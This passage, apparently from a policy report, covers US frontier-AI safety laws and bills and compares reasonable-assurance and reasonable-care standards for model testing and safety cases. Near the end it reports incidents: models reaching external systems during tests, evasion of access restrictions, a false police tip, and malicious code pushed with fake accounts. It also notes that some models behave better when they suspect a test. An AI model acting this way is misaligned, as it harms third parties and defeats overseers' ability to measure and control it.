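New York's legislature originally went further than California's. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 as barring large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban resembled the one in the final text of SB 1047 and would have raised the same question of whether a careful company could break it unknowingly.

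New York's RAISE Act no longer bans developers from releasing a model because it is too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The amending bill, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that has no such ban.

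The idea of care remains only in the legislature's findings, the introductory statements that explain why it acted. There the legislature writes that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". The findings create no duty that the state could enforce, but a lawyer might quote them to a judge as evidence of what New York expects of developers.

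The operative text follows California's closely, including the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Its framework requirement is slightly stricter: the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, where California's word is "approaches". The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers, although the rule against misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers.

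New York also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement consists of the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a developer could complete it without having tested anything, even though the requirement resembles a license.

Individuals cannot sue for violations of RAISE. But the act preserves duties and remedies under other law, so a developer that complies with it still owes reasonable care to the people its model might hurt.

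### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as following the same template as the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's list of ten matters almost word for word. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2028.

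Illinois added a yearly independent audit, which also starts in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework section, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which overstates what the statute requires, because a developer whose framework allows risky releases could still pass.

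The audit requirement may bring reasonable assurance back into the law. The statute requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial auditing, those standards require the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. An Illinois auditor who applied the same standard would need reasonable assurance that the developer had followed its framework. That would test compliance strictly but would not show whether the model was safe.

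| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Large developers must publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes, describing it "in detail" | Yes |
| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
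| Level of safety required before release | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) |

The Illinois penalties in the table come from the engrossed bill, the version the state Senate first passed. Like New York's act, that version barred private suits for violations and preserved duties under other law.

### Federal proposals

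Congress has not enacted its own standard. None of the main proposals is known to revive reasonable assurance as the test for a developer's self-assessment, and they instead use several other tests.

The Senate negotiators' draft would create a duty of care, but its content is uncertain because they had published no text by mid-September. Senate aides told Reuters, according to Stan, that companies would have to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks". That duty could be weaker than reasonable care, since a company can sincerely have a goal and pursue it badly. It would be about as strong if the bill also required reasonable steps toward the goal. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it displaced negligence suits as well, developers might owe a weaker duty than they do now.

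Two days after that report, a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged Senate leaders in a letter to have the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The coalition did not propose specific standards. It argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. The same criticism fairly applies to a law that lets each company write its own framework.

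Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill does define a level of safety, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

The July definition resembles the weighing of costs and benefits in negligence law, but it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. Suppose a model is expected to save 500 lives a year through better medicine, and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so the model passes. Now suppose a cheap filter would reduce the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000. A negligence court would ask about the filter, because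 it prevents 90 expected deaths a year at little cost, and would probably find a company careless for leaving it out. Read literally, the July definition does not require the filter. Officials could close this gap through their regulations, and a strict assessor might read "adequate" to include cheap precautions.

The bill does not specify how sure anyone must be of these estimates, which would be very rough for catastrophic risks. But it would take the final judgment away from the developer. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization would report at least every six months on whether the company's mitigation was adequate. It could lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem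 and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict that Illinois's auditors lack. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises it for holding companies and verifiers to "one public standard".

The July text was more lenient on misleading statements. It prohibited only those that a developer "knowingly" made in its transparency reports, so a careless but honest error would not have been a violation.

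Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the new version the least prescriptive of the three serious bills before Congress and report that it sets no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

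Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Self-assessment would be only the first step, because the developer's evidence would have to persuade an official. Doubt would count against release, as it would under a reasonable-assurance rule, however the regulator worded its test. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The June executive order, however, expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

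The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability applies however careful the developer was, it amounts to strict liability for those actions. A good assessment would still help a developer avoid harm, but it would not be a defense if harm occurred.

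### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, but it would not set a level of safety that developers must meet before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case.

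A requirement that the threat be imminent would rarely reach a developer whose evidence was merely weak. Ambiguous results on a biology test do not show that a catastrophe is imminent, and might not show that one is likely. The final text of SB 1047 also relied on courts to stop a release, but it did not limit injunctions to imminent threats.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the critics' case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute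 for Law & AI predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, and the draft would have overridden state laws that might fill the gap.

Hashim likes some parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Requiring the government to prove its case also has a reasonable purpose, since officials could use a power to block models to punish a company they dislike. That does not explain why the evaluators would need no license. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

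### Safe harbors

Other proposals would give developers a safe harbor, a rule that shields a defendant from liability, or presumes that it took care, if it met stated conditions. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The bill did not become law that year.

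This presumption may help developers less than it seems to, because the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It would probably help most with juries, who might be reluctant to second-guess an official certificate. Supporters can argue that a specialist certifier understands model testing better than a jury and can update its requirements each year. But Bullock's objection to Anthropic's evaluators also applies here, because developers would choose their certifiers and could look for a lenient one.

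Other bills would leave developers liable only for reckless or intentional conduct. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026 with OpenAI's support, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered similar conditional protection for AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Under a recklessness standard, the company with the ambiguous biology test would almost always avoid liability, because it could not have learned from that test that harm was highly probable. A developer might even be better off with a weak test than with a strong one that revealed a danger.

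The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a blueprint for governing frontier AI that included liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". It called the liability provision the hardest part of the plan to pin down, because the blueprint stated only a principle and left others to turn it into a workable standard. In its view, how much force the plan's other obligations had would depend on that work.

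### Colorado's reasonable-care duty

Colorado is the only state that wrote a duty of reasonable care into a broad AI statute. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. A developer that met the act's documentation requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. SB 813 proposed a similar presumption for certified developers.

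The duty appears to have ended before it took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. The replacement relies on consumer notices and a right to human review, starting in 2027. The original act concerned discrimination and would have had little bearing on whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

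## Assessing a model to a standard of reasonable assurance

No frontier AI law now requires a developer to have reasonable assurance that its model is safe, but American regulators have used the phrase for decades for nuclear reactors, medical devices and company accounts. A developer that wrote the standard into its safety framework, or an auditor working under the Illinois law, would probably look to these fields for its meaning. None defines it as a percentage, and they differ in who has to be assured and on what evidence.

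| Field | What needs reasonable assurance | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | That a plant will run without undue risk to the public | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Measurements, engineering analysis, expert testimony and compliance with detailed rules |
| Medical devices | That a device is safe and effective for its intended use | The Food and Drug Administration | "Valid scientific evidence" |
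| Financial audits | That a company's accounts contain no material misstatement | An independent auditor | Evidence that the auditor gathers and tests |
| Accounting controls | That a company's controls produce reliable financial reports | The company's own management | Records that an outside auditor can check |

### Nuclear licensing and the 95 percent argument

The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to give "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and regulators have long interpreted this as requiring reasonable assurance of protection. When builders found a geological fault under a plant site in Virginia, opponents argued that the operator had to prove the site's safety beyond a reasonable doubt. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected that standard, reasoning that the regulations required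 operation "without undue risk" and so allowed some risk.

The licensing board in that case had treated reasonable assurance as "a clear preponderance of the evidence". The court did not have to decide whether that was right, because it thought the evidence met even the opponents' standard. Geologists had examined a layer of soft, weathered rock lying across the fault. Any movement of the fault would have damaged the layer, which was intact and at least 500,000 years old.

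A later dispute, over the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, was about numbers. The plant's forty-year license was due to expire in April 2009, and its operator, AmerGen, had applied to run it for twenty more years. The reactor sat inside a steel shell designed to withstand the heat and pressure if a cooling pipe broke. Leaking water had corroded part of the shell that touched a bed of sand. AmerGen removed the sand, coated the steel with epoxy and concluded that the corrosion had stopped. A coalition of citizens' and environmental groups argued that AmerGen's plan for monitoring the steel was inadequate.

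A licensing board heard the case in September 2007. *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009), in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission upheld the board, sets out the central calculation. The steel had to average at least 0.736 inch thick, and the board found that it exceeded this by at least 0.064 inch. Corrosion would remove at most 0.0035 inch a year, or 0.014 inch in the four years between ultrasound measurements. AmerGen would therefore measure the steel again before corrosion had used up a quarter of the margin. The 0.736-inch minimum also included a safety margin, because at that thickness the worst accident the engineers analyzed would put the shell under half the stress needed to make it fail.

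The coalition argued that reasonable assurance required 95 percent confidence that the steel was thick enough. The commission held that reasonable assurance does not equal 95 percent confidence or any other percentage, and that it depends on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case" and on compliance with the commission's rules. AmerGen had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that it complied, meaning that compliance was more likely than not.

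A nuclear plant had to show only that it more likely than not met the rules, but the rules contained large margins, so a plant that probably met them was much more than probably safe. *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a law journal article, explains that compliance with the commission's regulations creates a presumption of reasonable assurance, which lasts until someone shows circumstances that cast doubt on it. AI developers have no comparable rules, so the confidence has to come from their own evidence and margins. A developer that showed only that its model was more likely safe than not could be accepting a nearly 50% chance that the model was dangerous, which would not be reasonable assurance.

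The coalition appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, and lost. In *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the judges declined to "second-guess technical decisions" within the commission's expertise. They had asked the parties whether the Fukushima accident two months earlier should change the result, and concluded that it should not. Courts give this deference to expert agencies, not to the companies those agencies regulate, so a developer that assessed its own model could not expect it.

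### Devices, audits and accounting controls

The detailed rules in medical device regulation define what counts as evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 860.7* (2012), a manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies only on "valid scientific evidence". This includes controlled trials, as well as weaker studies, well-documented case histories by qualified experts and substantial experience with a device already on the market, provided that experts could fairly conclude from them that the device is safe and effective. It excludes isolated case reports, unsupported opinions and reports without enough detail for a scientist to evaluate. If the same rule applied to AI models, a report that a company's staff had spent a week trying to misuse a model and found nothing alarming would not count unless it recorded what they tried and what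 happened.

The FDA also judges a device for particular patients under particular conditions of use, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable injury. People use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything, so a developer that borrowed the FDA's approach would need separate evidence for each kind of harm.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards that auditors of public companies follow. Its *AS 1000* (2024) describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". An auditor reaches it through "due professional care", which includes reasonable care, diligence, and skepticism. The auditor may not assume that management is honest or settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. Reasonable care does not guarantee reasonable assurance, though. An auditor who cannot get sufficient evidence must decline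 to give an opinion or withdraw, however diligently they worked.

Accountants also offer a weaker form of assurance, called limited assurance. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking information other than past financial results, such as a company's emissions report, covers both kinds. In a reasonable-assurance report, the practitioner gives an opinion on whether the information is right. In a limited-assurance report, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the information is materially wrong. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, reasonable assurance takes about as much work as a financial audit, while limited assurance can range from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable. An AI developer that reports only that its tests found no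 sign of a dangerous capability is giving something like limited assurance, and the strength of that assurance depends on how thorough the tests were.

Accounting controls are the closest parallel to an AI developer's self-assessment, because here too the company judges itself. These are procedures that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Each year a public company's management must evaluate whether its controls give reasonable assurance of reliable financial reports. The Securities Exchange Act defines reasonable assurance as the degree that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) adds that "reasonable" allows a range of judgments and methods. It also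 quotes a congressional report that treats the costs of compliance as relevant, which brings the definition close to reasonable care.

The SEC limits this freedom. Management must keep evidence that would let an outside auditor follow its work. It may not call its controls effective if it knows of even one material weakness, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of the controls missing a serious error. An AI developer that adopted the same rule could not claim reasonable assurance while it knew of a reliable way around its safeguards, even if its other tests went well.

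The Exchange Act's definition is flawed when applied to catastrophic risk. A prudent official looking after their "own affairs" would worry about the company's survival, its investors and its reputation. A pandemic would do far more harm to everyone else, so the official could be satisfied with too little assurance. The nuclear rules avoid this problem because they concern risk to the public and someone outside the company decides whether the assurance is sufficient.

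### Defining the harm and leaving a margin

Suppose the company whose biology test came out ambiguous wants to meet the standard before it releases its model. It needs a claim about a specific harm, kind of person and version of the model, because no test could confirm a claim as vague as "the model is safe". For example, it might claim that a person with no biology training who uses the released model, with its filters on, is at most slightly more likely to produce a dangerous pathogen than they would be with a search engine. It then has to decide how large an increase counts as slight. There is no agreed number for this, whereas Oyster Creek's engineers had a minimum thickness in inches.

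Developers' own frameworks leave much of this to judgment. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of company leaders advises on the safeguards, top management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. As with accounting controls, the people who must be satisfied work for the company or sit on its board, but public companies also have an outside auditor.

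The claim should also specify when it applies. A claim about the released product does not cover a model that causes harm during testing. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated three months earlier, already covered some internal use, where the risk was a model getting around the company's oversight. A developer seeking reasonable assurance would probably need at least two claims, one for release and one for the period before it.

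The company then needs a margin for changes to the model after release. Users find better prompts, connect the model to new tools and fine-tune it on specialist data, and the early drafts of SB 1047 told developers to allow for modification. The company can test for this before release by removing the model's tendency to refuse, fine-tuning it on biology papers, giving it search and laboratory software, and then seeing what it can do. It should also set its own limit below the level at which the harm becomes plausible, so that a modest improvement after release doesn't push the model past that level.

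At Oyster Creek, the board could compare the margin with a yearly rate of corrosion. But nobody has a reliable figure for how quickly users will draw new abilities out of a model, so a developer cannot work out how long its margin will last. The sensible response is to retest often, and whenever something important changes, such as the release of a new tool that lets the model run experiments. A developer that controls access to its model can retest it and withdraw it if the results are bad.

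### What the tests can establish

The company can try to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that its safeguards will keep people from using it. Evidence that the model lacks the ability is better where it is available, because it does not depend on the safeguards working. This evidence can sometimes be very strong. If a model fails at basic steps that any attempt to make a pathogen would require, even after experts have fine-tuned it and given it tools, the company does not need to measure exactly how it does on the harder ones. The undisturbed rock at North Anna similarly ruled out recent movement of the fault, however the standard was worded. A developer well behind the frontier may be able to argue this way, but a developer at the frontier increasingly cannot.

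A model that can do some of the steps needs a closer measurement, and an experiment with volunteers may be too small to provide it. Suppose that 40 volunteers had the company's model and 40 had only a search engine, and that 8 people in the first group (20 percent) and 5 in the second (12.5 percent) finished the test tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, meaning the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 9 percentage points in favor of the search engine to about 24 points in favor of the model. Given this result, the model could make no difference or could nearly triple a novice's chance of success. To narrow the range to 5 points on either side of the estimate, the company would need about 400 volunteers in each group.

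A small trial makes release easier if a company's framework treats a model as dangerous only when the difference is statistically significant, because small trials seldom produce significant differences. Under a reasonable-assurance standard, a small trial makes release harder, because the company has to show that even the unfavorable end of the range of plausible results is tolerable. The standard therefore gives companies a reason to pay for better tests if they expect favorable results.

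Breadth of testing matters as well as size. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied use of outside testers. The index compares companies with each other, so a company can rank first without having reasonable assurance about any particular harm.

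### Counting clean trials

If the model has the dangerous ability, the company has to rely on its safeguards. Suppose testers try thousands of times to get pathogen instructions past the filters and always fail. This shows that the filters rarely let such requests through, but not that they never do.

The arithmetic is short. Call the true failure rate of the filters *p*. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that *n* attempts produce no failure at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company wants the highest failure rate that could still plausibly have produced its clean record. By convention, statisticians set "plausibly" at a 5 percent chance, so they solve

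(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the company would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure during its tests. The table gives the bound for several numbers of trials without a failure, and the number of failures to expect in a million real attempts if the true rate equals the bound.

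| Clean trials | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A company that ran 30,000 trials without a failure could still expect as many as 100 failures in a million attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure leads to. It hardly matters if 100 people get a rude poem, but giving even one determined person a working recipe for a pathogen may be too many failures. That person would still need materials, equipment and some skill, so a failure of the filters does not by itself cause a catastrophe. The company may count those obstacles in its favor if it supplies evidence about them.

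The 95 percent figure here is a statistical convention with no special standing in law, as the Oyster Creek decision illustrates. A company that wanted 99 percent confidence would need about 4,600 clean trials, instead of 3,000, for a bound of 1 in 1,000.

If one of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The company will presumably fix the flaw, and it should then run the whole test again, because the earlier trials were done on the old version. Repeated testing can also mislead. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the company keeps making small changes that do not help, running 3,000 trials after each. Each run has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, so after 14 runs the chance that at least one showed none is slightly more than half. Reporting only that run would give a false impression, so an honest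 assessment has to count all of them.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release. Neither assumption is safe for an AI model. Testers might word each of 30 tricks for getting past the filters in 100 different ways, which makes 3,000 attempts. If all the versions of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, those attempts give the company little more information than 30 independent trials would. In the worst case, the bound is then about 1 in 10.

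Real attackers also retry when they fail, learn from each failure, and tell others when they succeed, so their attempts are not a random sample. If 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds on average, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. They could then reuse the method and post it online, and the average rate the company measured would no longer hold.

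The company therefore has to argue that its tests were at least as hard as real use. It can hire people who break safeguards for a living, pay them for each success, and give them more time and information than an outsider would have. It can draw some test requests from records of how people use its earlier models. It can also withhold a set of attacks from the engineers who build the filters, so that they cannot tune the filters to those attacks. The attackers are still not a random sample, but these steps let the company argue that the failure rate in its tests probably exceeds the rate in ordinary use. It should then watch for new tricks after release, since the argument weakens as attackers learn.

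Engineers in other fields can often extrapolate because they understand the mechanism. The Oyster Creek board could predict how fast the steel would thin without data from thousands of identical plants, because it knew where moisture would collect and could measure how much metal corrosion had already removed. Researchers understand much less about why a model answers one harmful request and refuses another, so developers depend more on counting how often each happens.

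### Building and challenging a safety case

All this evidence needs some arrangement, or a reader will see a pile of test scores and no reason to believe the conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with the main claim, breaks that into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. It also states the assumptions on which the argument depends. A simplified case for the company's biology claim might run like this:

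- **Main claim:** for the next six months, the released model will not make a novice more than slightly more likely to produce a dangerous pathogen.
- **The filters stop nearly all harmful requests.** Testers made 30,000 varied attempts without success. This assumes that the attempts were independent and at least as hard to block as real ones.
- **Staff notice and block people who keep trying.** The company ran drills in which its own testers posed as attackers. This assumes that real attackers will not spread their attempts over many accounts.
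- **Anyone who does get through still faces large practical obstacles.** Outside biologists assessed the remaining steps. This assumes that the model cannot also help with those steps.
- **The company will find out if the argument stops being true.** It will retest every month and withdraw the model if a general method of getting past the filters appears.

Setting the argument out this way lets a critic attack a particular line. In this example the fourth line looks weak, because a model that helps with one step may well help with the next. The layout also exposes a common mistake in combining safeguards, which is to multiply their failure rates without checking whether they fail together. If the filters fail once in 1,000 attempts and the staff miss one attacker in 10, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. If the disguise that fools the filters also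 fools the staff, the rate is still 1 in 1,000.

OpenAI introduced safety cases of its own in 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes them as evidence-based safety arguments, and the company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The paper also describes measures that could support a claim about a model still in training. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A safety case would list each measure separately, with its own evidence. The ability to stop output within 35 seconds, for instance, helps only if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

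A developer that writes its own safety case will tend to find it convincing, so someone else has to look for its flaws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described Oyster Creek as its most extensive license renewal review to date, and credited an advisory committee, the licensing board and citizens' groups as well as its own staff. Challenges can improve a case even when they don't defeat it. One of the Oyster Creek judges agreed with the result but wanted a fuller computer analysis of the shell, and the commission told its staff to strengthen their review of that analysis.

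The Oyster Creek coalition was outmatched, though. The board rejected six of its seven challenges before the hearing, mainly because it had raised them too late. At the hearing it had one witness, against fifteen for AmerGen and five for the commission's staff. An outside evaluator who gets a week with a model and no access to the company's own results would be in a similar position. To be useful, challengers need time, technical access and the right to report what they find. They should also be independent, which the PCAOB tests by asking whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. Standards for AI auditors are still being developed, and OpenAI has supported a California bill on the subject, AB 1405.

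### Objections to using the standard for AI

Critics of reasonable assurance argue that tests can miss what a model is able to do. A tester who fails to get a model to design a toxin may have used the wrong prompt, and someone else may find the right one a month after release. A developer can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by fine-tuning the model before testing, having different teams test for the same ability and leaving a safety margin. If the remaining doubt is large, the developer could follow the rule that auditors do not give an opinion without sufficient evidence, which would mean delaying release or restricting it to customers the developer knows.

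A more serious problem for the statistics is that models may recognize tests. In 2026, several evaluators reported that newer models more often showed signs of suspecting they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 30,000 clean trials measure only its behavior under test, and running 300,000 would only make that measurement more precise. More realistic tests help, though developers cannot easily tell whether they are realistic enough. The problem is smaller where the safeguard does not depend on the model's cooperation. For example, a separate filter that scans every answer for pathogen instructions works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. For the risk that the model itself would misbehave, a developer would do better to base its case on containment and monitoring than on the model's good behavior in tests.

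Open models raise a different difficulty because, once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither retest nor recall the copies. Evidence about filters is therefore irrelevant, and the safety case has to rest almost entirely on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and retrained it. Many smaller models could pass that test, but for the most capable ones, reasonable assurance might rule out open release altogether. Supporters of open models would say this seriously harms research and competition. Defenders of the standard could answer that an irreversible release should require better evidence than one the developer can quickly end.

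The last objection is that reactors have an operating history and frontier models do not. When engineers at North Anna worried that a new lake might set off earthquakes, they could compare all twelve documented cases of a reservoir doing so with thousands of reservoirs that had filled without incident. No such record exists for models that could help design weapons. However, the early nuclear regulators had the same problem. They acknowledged in their siting rules that they lacked the experience to write detailed standards, and they required safeguards to reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". In practice this meant extra protection. At North Anna, the operator had to install earthquake monitors even though every study had come out in its favor. An AI developer can do something similar by releasing a model to a few hundred customers first and widening access as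 evidence comes in.

However, experience of rare disasters accumulates slowly. The 3/*n* rule for trials also works for time. A developer whose model has been in use for one year without a catastrophe can be 95 percent confident only that such a model causes fewer than three a year. It would need 300 years without a catastrophe to lower that bound to one a century. Near misses are much more common and therefore more informative. When a filter lets through a request that the user then abandons, or a model reaches a system it should not have been able to reach, the developer learns which part of its safety case was wrong.

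## Assessing a model to a standard of reasonable care

A developer working to a standard of reasonable care has to behave as a prudent developer would, but does not have to establish that its model is safe. It has to identify the harms it can foresee, investigate them, list the available precautions, adopt those whose benefits justify the burden, and decide whether a reasonable person would accept the remaining risk. The steps overlap in practice, because a test for one danger often reveals another.

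### Which harms are foreseeable

Negligence law holds a developer responsible only for harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. Choi explains that the precise manner of an injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. A company that should have expected criminals to use its model for break-ins cannot escape liability just because the burglars wrote an unusual prompt.

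Two reports from October 2026 widened the range of harm that developers can foresee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting software flaws, getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on real websites. The form was for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it during an automated test that told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model submitted an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and several other actions but "did not rule out form submissions".

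The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a hacking exercise in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI states that no real-world harm resulted.

The date of a developer's decision matters a good deal. In June 2026, a developer could have argued that nobody expected a model to invent a crowd of supporters to get its code accepted. By December that argument was much weaker, and not only for Anthropic, because the reports were public and the law expects every developer to know what a reasonably prudent one knows.

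Lawyers would still argue over how broadly to describe what the reports made foreseeable. Suppose a model wipes a hospital's database while working on an unrelated task. The hospital would say the reports had warned of models getting around restrictions to complete tasks. The developer would say they had warned only of unwanted web forms and rejected code. Choi's emphasis on the general nature of the harm favors the hospital. The reports would be of little use to either side in a case about a pathogen, but the developer's own safety framework would be better evidence, because a company that has published a plan for managing biological risk can hardly claim that the risk never occurred to it.

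Choi also rejects the defense that an unpredictable model is an independent actor, because the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls. The defense is stronger if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

The model also has to add to the harm. The final text of SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the model. The company with the ambiguous biology test was therefore right to compare its model with a search engine.

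### Investigating a known danger

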